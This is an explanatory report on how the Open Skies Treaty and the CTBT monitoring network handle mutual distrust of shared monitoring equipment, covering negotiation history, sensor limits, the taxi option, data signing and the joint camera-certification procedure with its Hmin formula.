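# Jointly certified monitoring equipment in the Open Skies Treaty and the CTBT monitoring network

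## The two treaties and the problem of trusting monitoring equipment

Arms control agreements often depend on instruments such as cameras, seismometers and radiation detectors. The state under observation and the state that relies on the readings must trust the same equipment but have opposite reasons to distrust it. Two agreements from the 1990s dealt with this problem among rival powers. The Treaty on Open Skies lets its members fly unarmed aircraft with cameras and other sensors over one another's territory, after states have jointly tested the aircraft and sensors. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) bans nuclear explosions and provides for a worldwide network of stations to detect them. Host countries run the stations to common technical standards.

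People designing agreements on AI chips study these treaties because their agreements would pose the same problem. A state would have to let a device report to its rivals on how the state uses its chips, without revealing anything else, and the rivals would have to believe the reports. Shared equipment operated under both treaties for years, so designers can study the procedures that failed as well as those that worked.

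### What each side fears

The host state, where the monitoring takes place, worries that foreign equipment will collect more than the agreement allows. The Congressional Research Service's *The Open Skies Treaty* recounts that when President Eisenhower first proposed mutual overflights in 1955, the Soviet leadership refused, arguing that the flights would legalise espionage. China raised a similar concern when it signed the CTBT. According to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* entry, China declared that it opposed any abuse of verification rights to infringe on its sovereignty, for example through espionage.

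The inspecting state, which relies on the readings, has the reverse worry. A host that supplies or maintains the equipment could fit a poor lens or an insensitive detector, or it could leave the sensor alone and change the data on their way out. *Authentication in Arms Control* (Tolk, 2015) distinguishes confidence that the hardware and software report accurately from assurance that the data came from the right equipment at the right time and that nobody has altered them since. The second does not provide the first, because data from a doctored seismometer are false even if nobody alters them afterwards.

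Specialists at the US weapons laboratories call the host's side of this work "certification" and the inspecting state's side "authentication". Under both treaties, however, "certification" means a finding that an aircraft or a station meets the agreed technical requirements.

Either worry is fairly easy to settle alone, as MacArthur, Hauck and Thron argued in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* (2012), a Los Alamos National Laboratory paper about instruments for checking nuclear warheads. Settling both together is harder, because a step that reassures one party often makes the other less sure. If the inspecting state brings its own detector in a locked case so that the host cannot tamper with it, the host cannot tell what else the device records inside a sensitive building. The host could instead build the detector and surround it with an "information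 barrier", layers of hardware, software and procedure that hide the detailed reading and release only a yes or no, for example whether the quantity of nuclear material exceeds an agreed threshold. That protects the host's secrets but withholds most of what the inspectors would need to check the answer.

The order of inspection is also a problem. Each party wants to be the last to inspect the instrument privately before use, because whoever inspects it last could also alter it. MacArthur and colleagues propose that the parties design the instrument together and build several identical units, all of which the host examines. The inspecting state then picks one at random for the measurement and takes at least one more home to test as it likes. A host that wanted to rig the result would have to rig many of the units, and the inspecting state might take a rigged one home. The scheme depends on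 both sides keeping track of the units between these steps, and MacArthur and colleagues concede that how to carry out random selection in practice is poorly understood. It also assumes that both governments want the agreement to succeed, so it doesn't cover the hardest case, in which one of them does not. Six years later, *An Architectural Approach to Authentication and Certification of Arms Control Equipment* (Tolk and Benz, 2018) still described giving both parties the same level of assurance as a continuing challenge.

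In *Trusting Embedded Hardware and Software in Treaty Verification Systems*, a Sandia National Laboratories paper, Brotz proposes a strict rule that equipment belongs to the party that last had sole control of it. A detector that the host bought off the shelf and kept in a storeroom counts as the host's, whoever made it. By this rule, a CTBT station is host equipment because the host's operators maintain it daily. An Open Skies aircraft can count as either side's equipment, depending on who brings it.

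According to Brotz, both parties test whether the equipment does what they agreed on and nothing more. Inspectors can check a simple device by eye or with X-rays. Software and programmable chips need other methods, because two devices that look identical can behave differently.

### The Treaty on Open Skies

Members of NATO and states of the former Eastern bloc signed the Open Skies Treaty in Helsinki on 24 March 1992. It did not enter into force until 1 January 2002 because Ukraine, Russia and Belarus ratified it late, according to *Open Skies* (Dunay, Krasznai and colleagues, 2004), a book from the UN's disarmament research institute. States made nearly 400 test flights in the meantime.

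A member may observe any point on another member's territory, and the host may restrict a flight only for safety reasons. The inspecting state gives at least 72 hours' notice before its team arrives, and the team must finish within 96 hours of arriving. Quotas cap the number of flights each member must accept. The original quotas were 42 a year each for the United States and Russia and between 2 and 12 for the other members, according to the Congressional Research Service. The inspecting state normally brings the aircraft, though the host may insist on supplying its own (the "taxi option").

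The treaty allows four kinds of sensor:

- optical cameras, which take still photographs with a resolution no finer than 30 centimetres;
- video cameras with a real-time display;
- infrared line scanners, which build up an image of heat on the ground, at 50 centimetres;
- sideways-looking radar, which works through cloud and in darkness, at 3 metres.

Dunay and colleagues write that these limits let the inspecting state reliably identify major weapon systems but not analyse them in detail. The host receives a copy of all the data, so it knows exactly what the visitors recorded. Other members get a report of the mission and may buy the data, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Treaty on Open Skies*. This access was much of the treaty's appeal for small countries without satellites. The United States and Russia already had their own satellites and expected to learn little from the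 flights.

The United States and Russia, whose rivalry gave rise to the treaty, have both left it. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Treaty on Open Skies* entry dates the US exit to 22 November 2020 and the Russian one to 18 December 2021. The United States cited Russian violations, and Russia complained that the remaining members would pass its data to the Americans. The treaty is still in force among the 32 states listed on the OSCE's *Open Skies Consultative Commission* page: Canada, Belarus, Ukraine, Georgia, Türkiye and most of the rest of Europe. Kyrgyzstan has signed but never ratified. The members' decision-making body, the Open Skies Consultative Commission (OSCC), meets in Vienna and acts by consensus, so one member can block a decision about equipment.

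### The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty

The CTBT opened for signature in New York on 24 September 1996, and 71 states signed that day. Its first article forbids "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion", as reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties* (2026). By July 2026 the treaty had 188 signatories and 179 ratifications, according to *Tonga ratifies CTBT completing treaty universalisation* (2026) by CTBTO, the treaty's organisation in Vienna.

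Even so, the treaty is not in force. It takes effect 180 days after all 44 states named in its Annex 2 ratify it, and nine of those ratifications are missing. Islands Business' *Tonga ratifies global nuclear test ban treaty in Pacific milestone* lists China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Russia and the United States, which have signed, and India, North Korea and Pakistan, which have not. Russia ratified in June 2000 and withdrew its ratification in November 2023, but remains a signatory. Lederer's *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the United States and Russia both threatened in late 2025 to resume testing. President Trump accused Russia and China of carrying out tests, which they deny.

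The monitoring network has grown even though the treaty has not yet taken effect. A Preparatory Commission of the signatories has existed since November 1996, and its provisional technical secretariat began work in March 1997. The secretariat's main task is to have the International Monitoring System (IMS) ready by the time the treaty enters into force. CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists 337 planned facilities in 89 countries as of the end of 2025.

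| Type of facility | What it measures | Planned | Certified, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary seismic station | Shock waves in the ground | 50 | 45 |
| Auxiliary seismic station | Shock waves in the ground, as a supplement to the primary stations | 120 | 110 |
| Hydroacoustic station | Sound waves in the oceans | 11 | 11 |
| Infrasound station | Sound in the air too low for human hearing | 60 | 54 |
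| Radionuclide station | Radioactive particles in the air and, at some stations, gases | 80 | 73 |
| Radionuclide laboratory | Samples from the radionuclide stations | 16 | 14 |
| Total | | 337 | 307 |

The network still had 307 certified facilities in July 2026. It has detected all of North Korea's declared tests.

Stations send their data over a secure network to a data centre in Vienna, which analyses them and passes the raw data and its own bulletins to member states. The states, not the organisation, judge whether anyone has broken the treaty. *Putting the CTBT into practice* (Coxhead and Jepsen, 2009) contrasts this with nuclear safeguards and the chemical weapons ban, where an international agency assesses the evidence and reports on compliance. Every government therefore has to decide for itself whether it trusts readings from equipment in other countries, some of them its rivals.

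### Visiting aircraft and resident stations

Open Skies uses few machines and many people. Aircraft and sensors from 16 states passed certification after the treaty entered into force, and joint teams prepare and carry out each flight. The equipment is used for a few days at a time, with people from both sides close enough to watch it and one another. Most members both host flights and conduct them over other states. A state that cheats as host will soon want an honest flight over another member, and MacArthur and colleagues count this kind of reciprocity as a restraint on hosts in general.

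A CTBT station runs all the time, often somewhere remote, with no representative of the inspecting states present. Over 130 stations needed maintenance or technical support in 2025, so people constantly have legitimate reasons to open the equipment. The inspecting states rely on agreed specifications, an international secretariat that checks stations against them, and technical protection of the data. They also rely on overlapping coverage. Coxhead and Jepsen point out that several stations, usually in different countries, would detect most events of interest. A host that falsified its own record of an explosion would still have to explain what stations in neighbouring countries had recorded. This protection is weaker for very small explosions, which fewer stations can pick out from the background of earthquakes and mining blasts.

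### Calibration, seals, hashes and keys

Both regimes, and most proposals for new ones, draw on a small stock of technical methods.

Calibration means comparing an instrument's readings with a known standard and then correcting or recording the difference. For a camera the standard can be a painted target with bars of known width, and for a radiation detector it can be a source of known strength. Calibration serves both parties because it can show that a camera captures as much detail as the agreement requires, but no more than it permits. *Authentication Procedures* (2001), a US working group's report, lists functional testing with trusted calibration sources among the ways to gain confidence in monitoring equipment. Such tests can be hard to make trustworthy. In warhead inspections, MacArthur and colleagues could hardly conceive of a way to place a standard inside the instrument without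 the host knowing which one it was, and a host who knew could arrange for the expected answer. Instruments also drift and wear out, so they need to be recalibrated.

A tamper-evident seal shows that someone has opened a container but does not prevent them from opening it. A simple seal is a wire loop through a lid, closed with a numbered cap that breaks when removed. More elaborate enclosures use electronic sensors that record any intrusion. Seals matter most to the inspecting state, because the equipment usually sits in a building that the host controls. They work only if someone later returns to examine them and can tell the original seal from a copy.

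A hash function is a calculation that turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. The widely used function SHA-256, for example, produces 256 bits. Changing a single character of the file gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two files that produce the same one. Inspectors can therefore compare the software in a device with an approved copy by comparing two short strings, which Brotz calls an exact comparison. A match proves that the copies are identical. It is much harder to determine whether the approved copy is free of hidden functions, and Brotz expects the methods for doing so to leave some doubt. The inspectors also need a trustworthy way to read the software out, since a doctored device could return the string they expect.

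Digital signatures rely on a pair of mathematically linked numbers, a private key and a public key. The device that produces the data keeps the private key secret, and anyone may have the public key. To sign a block of data, the device computes the data's hash, combines it with the private key to produce the signature, and sends the signature with the data. The recipient uses the public key to check that the signature matches the data. The check fails if anyone has changed the data on the way, and nobody without the private key can produce a new signature that passes.

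Signing leaves the data unencrypted, so the host can still read every measurement that leaves its territory, while the inspecting state can detect any change made after signing. This reassures the inspecting state without alarming the host, which is why CTBT stations sign data at the source. However, anyone who extracts the private key can sign whatever they like, so the key needs its own physical protection. A signature also covers only what reaches the signing device. If a host shakes the seismometer or feeds a false signal into the cable behind it, the false record will carry a valid signature.

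## How the Open Skies negotiators agreed on whose aircraft and which sensors

President Eisenhower's July 1955 proposal contained few technical details. The United States and the Soviet Union would exchange blueprints of their military establishments, photograph each other's territory from the air and take the pictures home to study. Nikolai Bulganin, the Soviet premier, replied that both countries were so large that either could hide whatever it wanted, and that the plan ignored forces stationed abroad. Dunay and colleagues find it plausible that the White House expected a refusal. Eisenhower had already approved the U-2, a high-altitude spy plane that would photograph Soviet territory with or without permission.

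At a conference in Stockholm between 1984 and 1986, European and North American states negotiated inspections of large military exercises and seriously debated whose aircraft to use. The Soviet Union wanted the host's aircraft and crew, NATO wanted the inspecting state's, and the neutral countries offered their own. Soviet negotiators objected that a foreign aircraft could carry intelligence equipment and be used to survey installations unrelated to the inspection. Under the final document, the host and the inspecting state would choose the aircraft "by mutual agreement". The document had no rule for cases where they couldn't agree, so the Open Skies negotiators had to start again on the question.

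### The opening positions

President George H. W. Bush revived the Open Skies idea in a speech at Texas A&M University on 12 May 1989, without briefing his NATO allies first. Mikhail Gorbachev accepted it in principle that September, in a letter reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Shevardnadze Gives Bush New Arms Proposals*. By December, NATO's joint position was that the inspecting state would fly its own aircraft with any imaging sensors it chose, and each alliance would keep its pictures to itself. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Intelligence and Security Implications of the Treaty on Open Skies* (1993), which draws on testimony from the chief US negotiator, John Hawes, explains that Warsaw Pact countries could have used Western pictures of their own forces to work out how visible those forces were and hide them better.

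Canada and Hungary tried out the procedure in January 1990. Hungarian officials spent about four and a half hours searching a Canadian C-130 transport plane for weapons before it flew over Hungary without sensors. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Verification Technologies* (1991), a report for the US Congress, says the participants feared that such a search might damage the plane.

The first full conference opened in Ottawa on 12 February 1990. German reunification dominated the foreign ministers' part of it, as Stepanov-Mamaladze (1990), an aide to the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, had predicted in *Teimuraz Stepanov-Mamaladze Diary*. The Soviet delegation rejected foreign aircraft. Viktor Karpov, a deputy foreign minister, argued that modern electronics could conceal "a tiny sensor which could collect a vast quantity of information" and that inspectors would hardly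 be able to find it. He proposed a common pool of aircraft, which nobody supported. Failing that, he wanted each host country to choose whose plane flew over it.

The Ottawa talks ended without agreement on any major issue. Before the next round, Shevardnadze told the Americans that readiness for an agreement was very low, according to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*.

In Budapest in April and May 1990, the Western states proposed a draft with eleven kinds of sensor. The imaging sensors were optical cameras, electro-optical cameras, radar, infrared video, forward-looking infrared sensors, infrared line scanners, and multispectral scanners, which record many bands of colour at once. The draft also included spectrometers, air samplers to detect chemical or radioactive traces, and magnetometers and gravity meters to detect metal and mass that photographs don't show.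 The Soviet Union offered optical cameras and a radar with a resolution of 10 metres.

The flights were meant to build confidence, and nobody could say how sharp a picture had to be for that, so neither side could prove the other wrong. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, this vagueness gave Soviet negotiators room to stall. The Ottawa communiqué had called for equipment "capable in all circumstances" of serving the treaty's goals. Western delegations took this to include night and cloud, and by the end of the Budapest round the Soviets had accepted radar in principle for that reason.

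The positions of 1989 and 1990 compare with the final treaty as follows.

| Question | NATO | Soviet Union | Treaty, 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finest camera resolution | 15 cm | 30 cm | 30 cm |
| Finest infrared resolution | 30 cm | No infrared | 50 cm |
| Finest radar resolution | 3 m | 10 m | 3 m |
| Whose aircraft | Inspecting state's | Host's choice, or a common pool | Inspecting state's, unless the host supplies its own |
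| Who sees the images | Each alliance its own | Every member | Every member, for a fee |
| Territory open to flights | All, subject to flight safety | Some areas closed to protect secrets | All, subject to flight safety |

### The resolution caps

The negotiators limited camera resolution to what an analyst needed to tell a tank from a truck. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, the United States and its allies wanted this level of detail, and everyone else eventually accepted it. Many European governments hoped to count armoured vehicles east of the Ural Mountains, where inspectors under the 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) could not go. Sharper pictures would have revealed a tank's model and equipment. Soviet officers knew that American satellites already took such pictures, but they did not want every member of the treaty to have them. Western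 governments also had reason to accept the limit, because they feared that terrorists might get hold of the images. The negotiators could not agree before signature on how to measure resolution, so they left that to the OSCC.

Infrared scanners worried the Soviet military more. An analyst can infer from an infrared image which vehicles and machines are in working order. Soviet negotiators at first refused infrared altogether, arguing that sharp infrared images would help an attacker plan. The Western states wanted it for northern winters, when there is little daylight for photography. The negotiators compromised on a coarser resolution limit than NATO had asked for, and for the first three years an inspecting state could use an infrared scanner only if the host agreed.

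In the autumn of 1991 the Soviet Union shifted its position on radar resolution from 10 metres to 3, but the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence attributes the final figure mostly to US concern about exporting anything better. The Defense Nuclear Agency, a Pentagon body, then had to develop a reliable radar with a resolution that poor. At 3 metres an analyst can make out large buildings and very large equipment, but not a tank. Radar, the only sensor that works through cloud, therefore cannot do the job that the negotiators had set for the cameras, and countries with overcast skies were harder to observe than the rest.

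Video cameras became a separate category because Russia objected to a broader one covering electro-optical sensors in general, which use many small light-sensitive elements instead of film and produce a digital image. American satellites had carried such sensors since the 1970s, whereas most Soviet and Russian imaging satellites still used film in the 1990s. Dunay and colleagues attribute the objection to this gap, since the broader category would have admitted a whole field in which the West was far ahead. Russia could accept video cameras, a narrow type of electro-optical sensor with a more restricted field of view than the large film cameras. The Western states settled for them because including them made it easier to add better electronic cameras later, which members eventually did.

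The Office of Technology Assessment reported that the Soviets accepted electro-optical cameras at the start of the talks, which is hard to reconcile with this. It was relying on press reports and other unclassified material while the talks were still going on. Dunay and colleagues wrote afterwards, with help from members of the German delegation, and their account is consistent with the final text, which does not use the term "electro-optical".

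By the spring of 1991 NATO had dropped magnetometers and gravity meters from its proposal and given low priority to air samplers and multispectral scanners. The treaty includes none of these, but the OSCC may add new sensor categories without a formal amendment if no member objects.

### Commercial sensors, silent aircraft and shared pictures

Under Article IV of the treaty, states may use only sensors that are "commercially available to all States Parties". The rule began with the East Europeans, who could no longer count on Soviet help with sensors and could not get the best equipment because of Western export controls. Early in the talks, they won a promise that all members would have access to the same capabilities. As a result, NATO aircraft could use only sensors that NATO was willing to sell to former enemies.

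Another reason the United States liked the rule was that foreign inspectors would examine the sensors before each flight, and the Americans did not want to show them classified equipment. The rule also makes cheating harder because, as the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence observed, a state that wanted to mount an illegal sensor in plain view would have to disguise it as a product on the market. The rule does little against Karpov's tiny sensor, which would be hidden from view.

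All the negotiators agreed from the beginning to exclude signals intelligence, the interception of radio and radar transmissions. Article IV forbids anyone on board to collect, process, retransmit or record electronic signals, except as needed to operate the aircraft and the agreed sensors. It also forbids equipment for these purposes, so an inspector who finds a hidden receiver does not have to prove that anyone switched it on.

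Article IX also bans transmitting sensor data from the aircraft during the flight. Dunay and colleagues describe this as a safeguard against using the images to aim an immediate attack, since at least a day passes between taking a picture and handing it over. The ban is also easy to police, because any unexplained signal from the plane is evidence of a violation, even if the host can't decode it.

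The sensors have covers that can be removed only from outside the aircraft, which stay on during the journey to and from the host's territory. After the flight, officials seal the film in containers with both sides present. These safeguards are weakest in a dispute over improper use of a sensor. The Senate committee found no procedure, short of force, for stopping the visitors from leaving with the disputed pictures.

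The idea of sharing the pictures came from the Soviet delegation, which proposed at Ottawa a single processing centre open to all members, whatever they paid towards it. The delegation complained that the Americans meant to collect information and "tuck it safely away". NATO rejected the proposal because it feared helping others improve their camouflage. That argument weakened as the sensor limits became precise, because a government that knows the exact resolution of the cameras flying overhead can calculate how visible its forces are without seeing the photographs. Meanwhile the Warsaw Pact was dissolving, and its smaller members, now without an alliance in which to pool information, pressed for access to pictures, particularly of Russia.

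Under the final text, members may buy copies made directly from the original. If two cameras on the aircraft produce two original negatives, the side that did not supply the plane chooses which negative to keep. The supplier cannot know in advance which one the other side will choose, so it gains little by tampering with one of them. Members may use the data only for the purposes of the treaty, a restriction negotiators adopted partly to keep the images from terrorist organisations.

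### The taxi option

These rules alone would not have satisfied the Soviet military, which feared that other states would hide forbidden sensors on their aircraft. Its answer was the taxi option, which gives the host state the right to supply the aircraft. The host must claim this right within 24 hours of receiving notice of a flight. Otherwise, the inspecting state may bring its own plane or another member's. Dunay and colleagues call this right decisive in winning the Soviet military's consent.

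In exchange, the Soviets dropped their demand for closed areas. They had wanted to bar flights over some zones for national security reasons and to keep aircraft at least 10,000 metres above nuclear power stations, chemical plants and densely populated areas.

Dunay and colleagues credit this bargain to Shevardnadze and the US secretary of state, James Baker, at a meeting in the Siberian city of Irkutsk in early October 1990. Elsewhere in the same book, they date a compromise between the two men on sensors to August. The Irkutsk meeting took place in August. The Los Angeles Times' *Baker, Shevardnadze OK Cooperation in Asia; No Afghan Breakthrough* (1990) reported from the city on 2 August that two days of talks had just ended, and the George H.W. Bush Presidential Library's *Records on the August 1990 Trip of Secretary of State James Baker* also places the consultations there that month.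 The newspaper article covered Afghanistan and missile production but did not mention Open Skies, so the evidence for the bargain's terms comes from the later history.

Whatever the ministers agreed in Siberia did not bind their negotiators for long. In July 1991 the Office of Technology Assessment still listed closed areas and the choice of aircraft among the unresolved disputes. The Senate committee reports that the Soviet Union did not drop its opposition to flights over its whole territory until the November 1991 session. The likely explanation is that Baker and Shevardnadze outlined the trade in 1990 but the Soviet government did not fully accept it until more than a year later.

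The taxi option removes the host's fear, but it lets the host fit poor cameras or leave out the radar. The United States and others therefore insisted that a host's plane carry the full number of every permitted type of sensor, at the best resolution the treaty allows. The host's plane must also be able to fly at least half the planned distance without refuelling. An inspecting state that brings its own plane may carry fewer or weaker sensors, since it has no reason to degrade its own images. The inspecting state may examine the sensors before take-off and post a representative at each sensor control station during the flight.

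Radar gets slightly more leeway. A host's radar must have a resolution no worse than six metres, which looks like twice the limit of three. The two figures come from different methods of measurement, however, and by the method used for the host's minimum the treaty's limit corresponds to five metres. A host can therefore blunt its radar by only one metre. (Dunay and colleagues apply the six-metre rule to aircraft that the inspecting state brings, but the treaty's text applies it to the host's.)

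These obligations did not apply in full at first. During a transition of three to four years, a host could offer a short-range plane with either a single panoramic camera or two framing cameras. Russia planned to use the An-30, a propeller aircraft whose cameras could not deliver the required resolution from high altitude, so it would have to fly low and cover much less ground. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence expected little or no wide-area coverage from such flights and added that Russian film might not suit American processing equipment. After signature, the United States pressed the OSCC into deciding on minimum camera performance for the period after the transition.

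The United States also kept the right to require a US plane for flights over its territory, but said it did not intend to exercise that right. Requiring a US plane would have removed the risk that Russian visitors would secretly collect signals. No rule limited the option, but using it would have invited Russia to do the same, and the United States wanted to fly its own aircraft over Russia.

### Good design or good timing

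Dunay and colleagues lean towards crediting the negotiators' success to the breakup of the Soviet Union more than to clever terms. In August 1991 hardliners in Moscow tried to seize power from Gorbachev and failed. They write that the coup "changed everything".

The timing supports them. Only a month before the coup, the Office of Technology Assessment described the talks as stalled. In early September the Soviet delegation arrived in Vienna without new instructions but acted as if it would soon have them, and it accepted March 1992 as a target for finishing. That autumn the Soviet Union conceded the 3-metre radar and agreed to open its whole territory. If the terms alone had been enough, the Irkutsk bargain should have produced a treaty in 1990.

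However, the talks had begun to make progress before August 1991, partly because NATO had softened its position on sharing raw data, sensor performance and who would own the aircraft. NATO also had a new reason to want a treaty. Before signing the CFE agreement, the Soviet Union had moved more than 55,000 tanks, armoured vehicles and artillery pieces out of the area it covered, to places that Open Skies flights could reach but most European states otherwise had no means of monitoring. In May 1991 Hungary and Romania had also signed their own open skies agreement, the first to put the idea into practice.

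Moscow did not give way on everything after the coup. It kept the taxi option, the coarser infrared limit and the exclusion of electro-optical sensors, and the 30-centimetre limit on cameras was the figure it had offered in Budapest. It would not have kept so many safeguards if it had merely been surrendering. The coup best explains why the Soviet leadership became willing to sign, but the Soviet military could accept the text because of the safeguards, most of which had been proposed before the coup.

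The mood of 1991 had passed by the time Russia considered ratifying the treaty. President Yeltsin sent it to parliament in September 1994, but parliament did not approve it until April 2001. Officers who remembered American spy flights opposed it, and a long feud between Yeltsin and parliament added to the delay. An analysis prepared for the legislators argued that the treaty served Russia's own interest. It estimated that images from the flights would make up 6 to 7 per cent of all the information Russia collected, at little expense, and suggested that Russia could recover some of the cost by leasing its observation aircraft to countries that had none.

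## How Open Skies aircraft and cameras are jointly tested and then kept under inspection

Any camera can stay within the 30-centimetre limit on resolution if the aircraft flies high enough. Almost every aerial camera shows finer detail than the limit allows when flown low enough, and the sharpest do so even from more than ten kilometres up. Other states therefore need to know the lowest height at which each camera may be used, which OSCC documents call Hmin. In a joint certification, states measure Hmin together on an aircraft of the type that will carry the camera. Until they have done so, no aircraft of that type may make observation flights under the treaty.

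Foreign officials at an Open Skies certification want proof that the camera won't record more detail than the treaty allows, as the title of a US Air Force conference paper, *When Better Resolution Is Not Good* (Simmons, 1996), suggests. The state presenting the aircraft would gain if its camera performed poorly in the test, because the other states would then agree to a low Hmin, the minimum height at which the camera may be used. If the camera worked better afterwards, it would exceed the treaty's limit on detail when used at that height. Many of the rules in the treaty's Annex D make it harder to stage a poor result.

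### The certification week

The procedure starts when the owner of the aircraft tells every member, at least 60 days ahead, which week it has chosen. The others have ten days to reply if they want to attend. The OSCC decides how many people may come. Annex D normally limits attendance to 40 people, with no more than four from any one state, though the OSCC has since agreed that it may admit more.

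At least 14 days before the start, the owner sends the participants a description of every part of each sensor and of its connections to the equipment that marks the images with data such as time and position. The owner also sends operating instructions and a photograph of each sensor outside the aircraft, in which the sensor must fill at least 80 per cent of the height or width. The participants later attach these documents to their report, so inspectors can compare the camera that arrives on a real flight with an agreed record.

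The visitors then have up to three eight-hour periods with the aircraft on the ground. Before they begin, the owner gives them the performance curve of each lens, the specifications of the film and of the machines that will develop it, and data from its own test flights on how resolution changes with height. The owner must give the visitors access to the entire aircraft, provide power to run the sensors, and remove panels that cover a sensor or its associated equipment. The visitors may film, measure and sketch, but may not damage or alter anything. They may take their notes home without showing them to the owner. They need the owner's approval for every tool except video cameras, sound recorders and hand-held computers.

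The owner also worries that one of the dozens of foreigners examining the aircraft, which usually belongs to its air force, could leave something behind. The visitors therefore list everything they bring, both sides review the list beforehand, and the owner may check afterwards that the visitors have removed every item.

The test flight takes place by day and in clear weather, unless the participants agree otherwise. For each camera, the aircraft makes at least five passes over a calibration target. Some of the foreign officials ride along to watch the operators, as seating allows. Others may visit the target to check that it meets the specification, though using instruments the owner provides. Officials also watch technicians unseal and develop the film. The owner pays for one valid test flight, and a state that wants more pays for them.

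### Reading the stripes

For cameras, the target is a series of black and white stripes. Dunay and colleagues describe the German version as a set of folding aluminium sheets with 19 pairs of black bars sprayed on them. The widest bars are 50 centimetres wide, and each pair is about 11 per cent narrower than the one before, down to 6.25 centimetres. The target also has two large panels, one black and one white, for measuring contrast.

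Ten analysts from different countries examine the backlit original negative through a magnifier, and each picks the narrowest pair of bars that he or she can still tell apart. The group drops the highest and lowest readings and averages the other eight, which removes outliers and limits how much a government can influence the result through its own analyst. A state that expects to be photographed would like the group to report very fine bars, because the aircraft would then have to fly higher, while the aircraft's owner would like it to report coarse ones.

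The treaty measures resolution by the width of one black bar, whereas specialists in aerial photography usually count the bar plus the white space next to it. The treaty's 30 centimetres therefore equal about 60 in the usual measure. Dunay and colleagues write that this surprised many observers and disappointed participants who had hoped for sharper pictures. They attribute the change in measure to an OSCC decision of June 1992, but Annex D, which the negotiators had completed by March, already equates resolution with the width of the smallest bar that an analyst can distinguish. The pictures are still sharp enough to tell a tank from a truck, as the negotiators had intended.

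The June decision, OSCC Decision Number Three, does contain the formula for Hmin. Its English text appears in Tractatenblad's *Verdrag inzake het open luchtruim, met bijlagen* (2002), an issue of the Dutch government's treaty series. With the symbols that Dunay and colleagues use, the formula is:

Hmin = (1/n) × Σ [ Hi × (La / Li) × (Ka / Ki)^0.45 ]

The sum runs over all n passes, of which there must be at least five. The symbols mean the following:

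- Hi is the aircraft's height above the ground, in metres, when the camera photographed the target on pass i;
- La is the agreed ground resolution, 30 centimetres;
- Li is the ground resolution that the analysts read from the negative, in centimetres;
- Ka is the agreed contrast, 0.4;
- Ki is the contrast in the image from pass i.

Contrast here means (C − 1) / (C + 1), where C is the ratio of the light the film received from the white parts of the target to the light it received from the black parts. The agreed value of 0.4 corresponds to a ratio of about 2.3 to 1. To work out the ratio from a negative, technicians need to know how dark the film turns for a given amount of light, so before the flight they expose a strip of the same film to 21 known steps of light. The exponent 0.45 comes from laboratory tests of several lenses.

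Suppose an aircraft passes over the target at 1,500 metres and the analysts read 28.1 centimetres, the sixth pair of bars on the German target. This is slightly better than 30 centimetres. The smallest detail the camera can resolve grows in proportion to height, so it would reach exactly 30 centimetres at 1,500 × 30 / 28.1, or about 1,600 metres. However, the contrast in the image was 0.5, and stripes are easier to see at high contrast. At the agreed contrast of 0.4, the camera would resolve less detail, so the aircraft may fly lower. The correction factor of (0.4 / 0.5)^0.45, or 0.904, lowers the height to about 1,450 metres. The participants average this figure with those from the other passes to obtain Hmin.

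The steps between the bars are large enough to affect the result. If all the analysts had chosen the next narrower pair, at 25 centimetres, the same pass would have given about 1,630 metres. Averaging over several analysts and passes reduces this effect, but it doesn't correct an error that everyone makes, such as one caused by a faulty target.

The formula also assumes that only height and contrast affect resolution. In 1994 D. G. Armstrong objected that visibility and particles in the air also affect it. According to Dunay and colleagues, data that Simmons later published from US flights fit the formula well in the clear weather that Annex D requires for the test.

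A radar's resolution doesn't depend on the aircraft's height, so to certify a radar the participants determine the resolution itself. Their target consists of nine corner reflectors, each made of three metal surfaces at right angles that reflect a radar beam back to its source. The reflectors stand in a square, at least 100 metres apart. Each appears in the radar image as a bright spot whose width gives the resolution. In the autumn of 1992 Denmark, Russia and Canada tried out three very different radars over such targets in Hungary, and in December the OSCC adopted a detailed method. The target for infrared scanners has alternating warm and cold bars that differ by three degrees.

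### Rehearsals and the first certifications

States had almost ten years to practise while the treaty awaited ratification. By the end of 2001 they had flown some 350 trial missions among themselves, and another 42 that involved countries outside the treaty. Germany took part in 38 per cent of them. The trials were easier than treaty flights because hosts could keep some of their airspace closed and only the states involved in a flight shared its pictures.

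Germany held what was probably the first full rehearsal of a certification in June 1997, at Köln-Wahn airfield. Twenty countries wanted to attend, and the organisers selected 40 observers according to the countries' flight quotas. The observers split into three groups to cover the aircraft, the film laboratory and the calibration target, which was about 80 kilometres away. On two days the aircraft circled over the target for about five hours while the crew tested combinations of camera, film, filter and altitude. Laboratory staff developed the film overnight with observers present. All 24 combinations passed. Germany had sent the documents in English and Russian four weeks ahead, which Dunay and colleagues believe made the week go more smoothly.

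A larger rehearsal at Fürstenfeldbruck, near Munich, in August 2001 brought together aircraft from Canada, Hungary, Russia, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. Every camera met expectations, but the test itself was flawed. The aircraft flew over a German and a French target, which gave Hmin values that differed by 20 per cent because their bars were spaced differently. If the higher figure is right, a camera used at the lower height will show details of about 25 centimetres instead of 30.

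Dunay and colleagues recommend that all states use one type of target. In December 2001, however, the OSCC confirmed that states have the right to name the target they use in a certification. An owner can therefore pick the design that yields the lower Hmin. The host can check the result later, because it provides the target for test flights on its territory. But if its target has a different design, the two sides may get different results even if neither has cheated.

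The OSCC had also made certification quicker. Under an arrangement from the late 1990s, an owner could submit Hmin values from its own tests, and the participants would only have to confirm them. Members used this arrangement to certify seven aircraft systems between April and July 2002. Hungary, Ukraine and the Russia-Belarus group went first, at a joint event in Nordholz in northern Germany, followed by the United States, the Pod Group, Bulgaria and the United Kingdom. The seven systems could serve 16 states because the Pod Group's ten countries, among them Canada, France and Italy, share a single container of cameras, which they hang under the wing of a C-130 transport plane. Regular observation flights began on 1 August.

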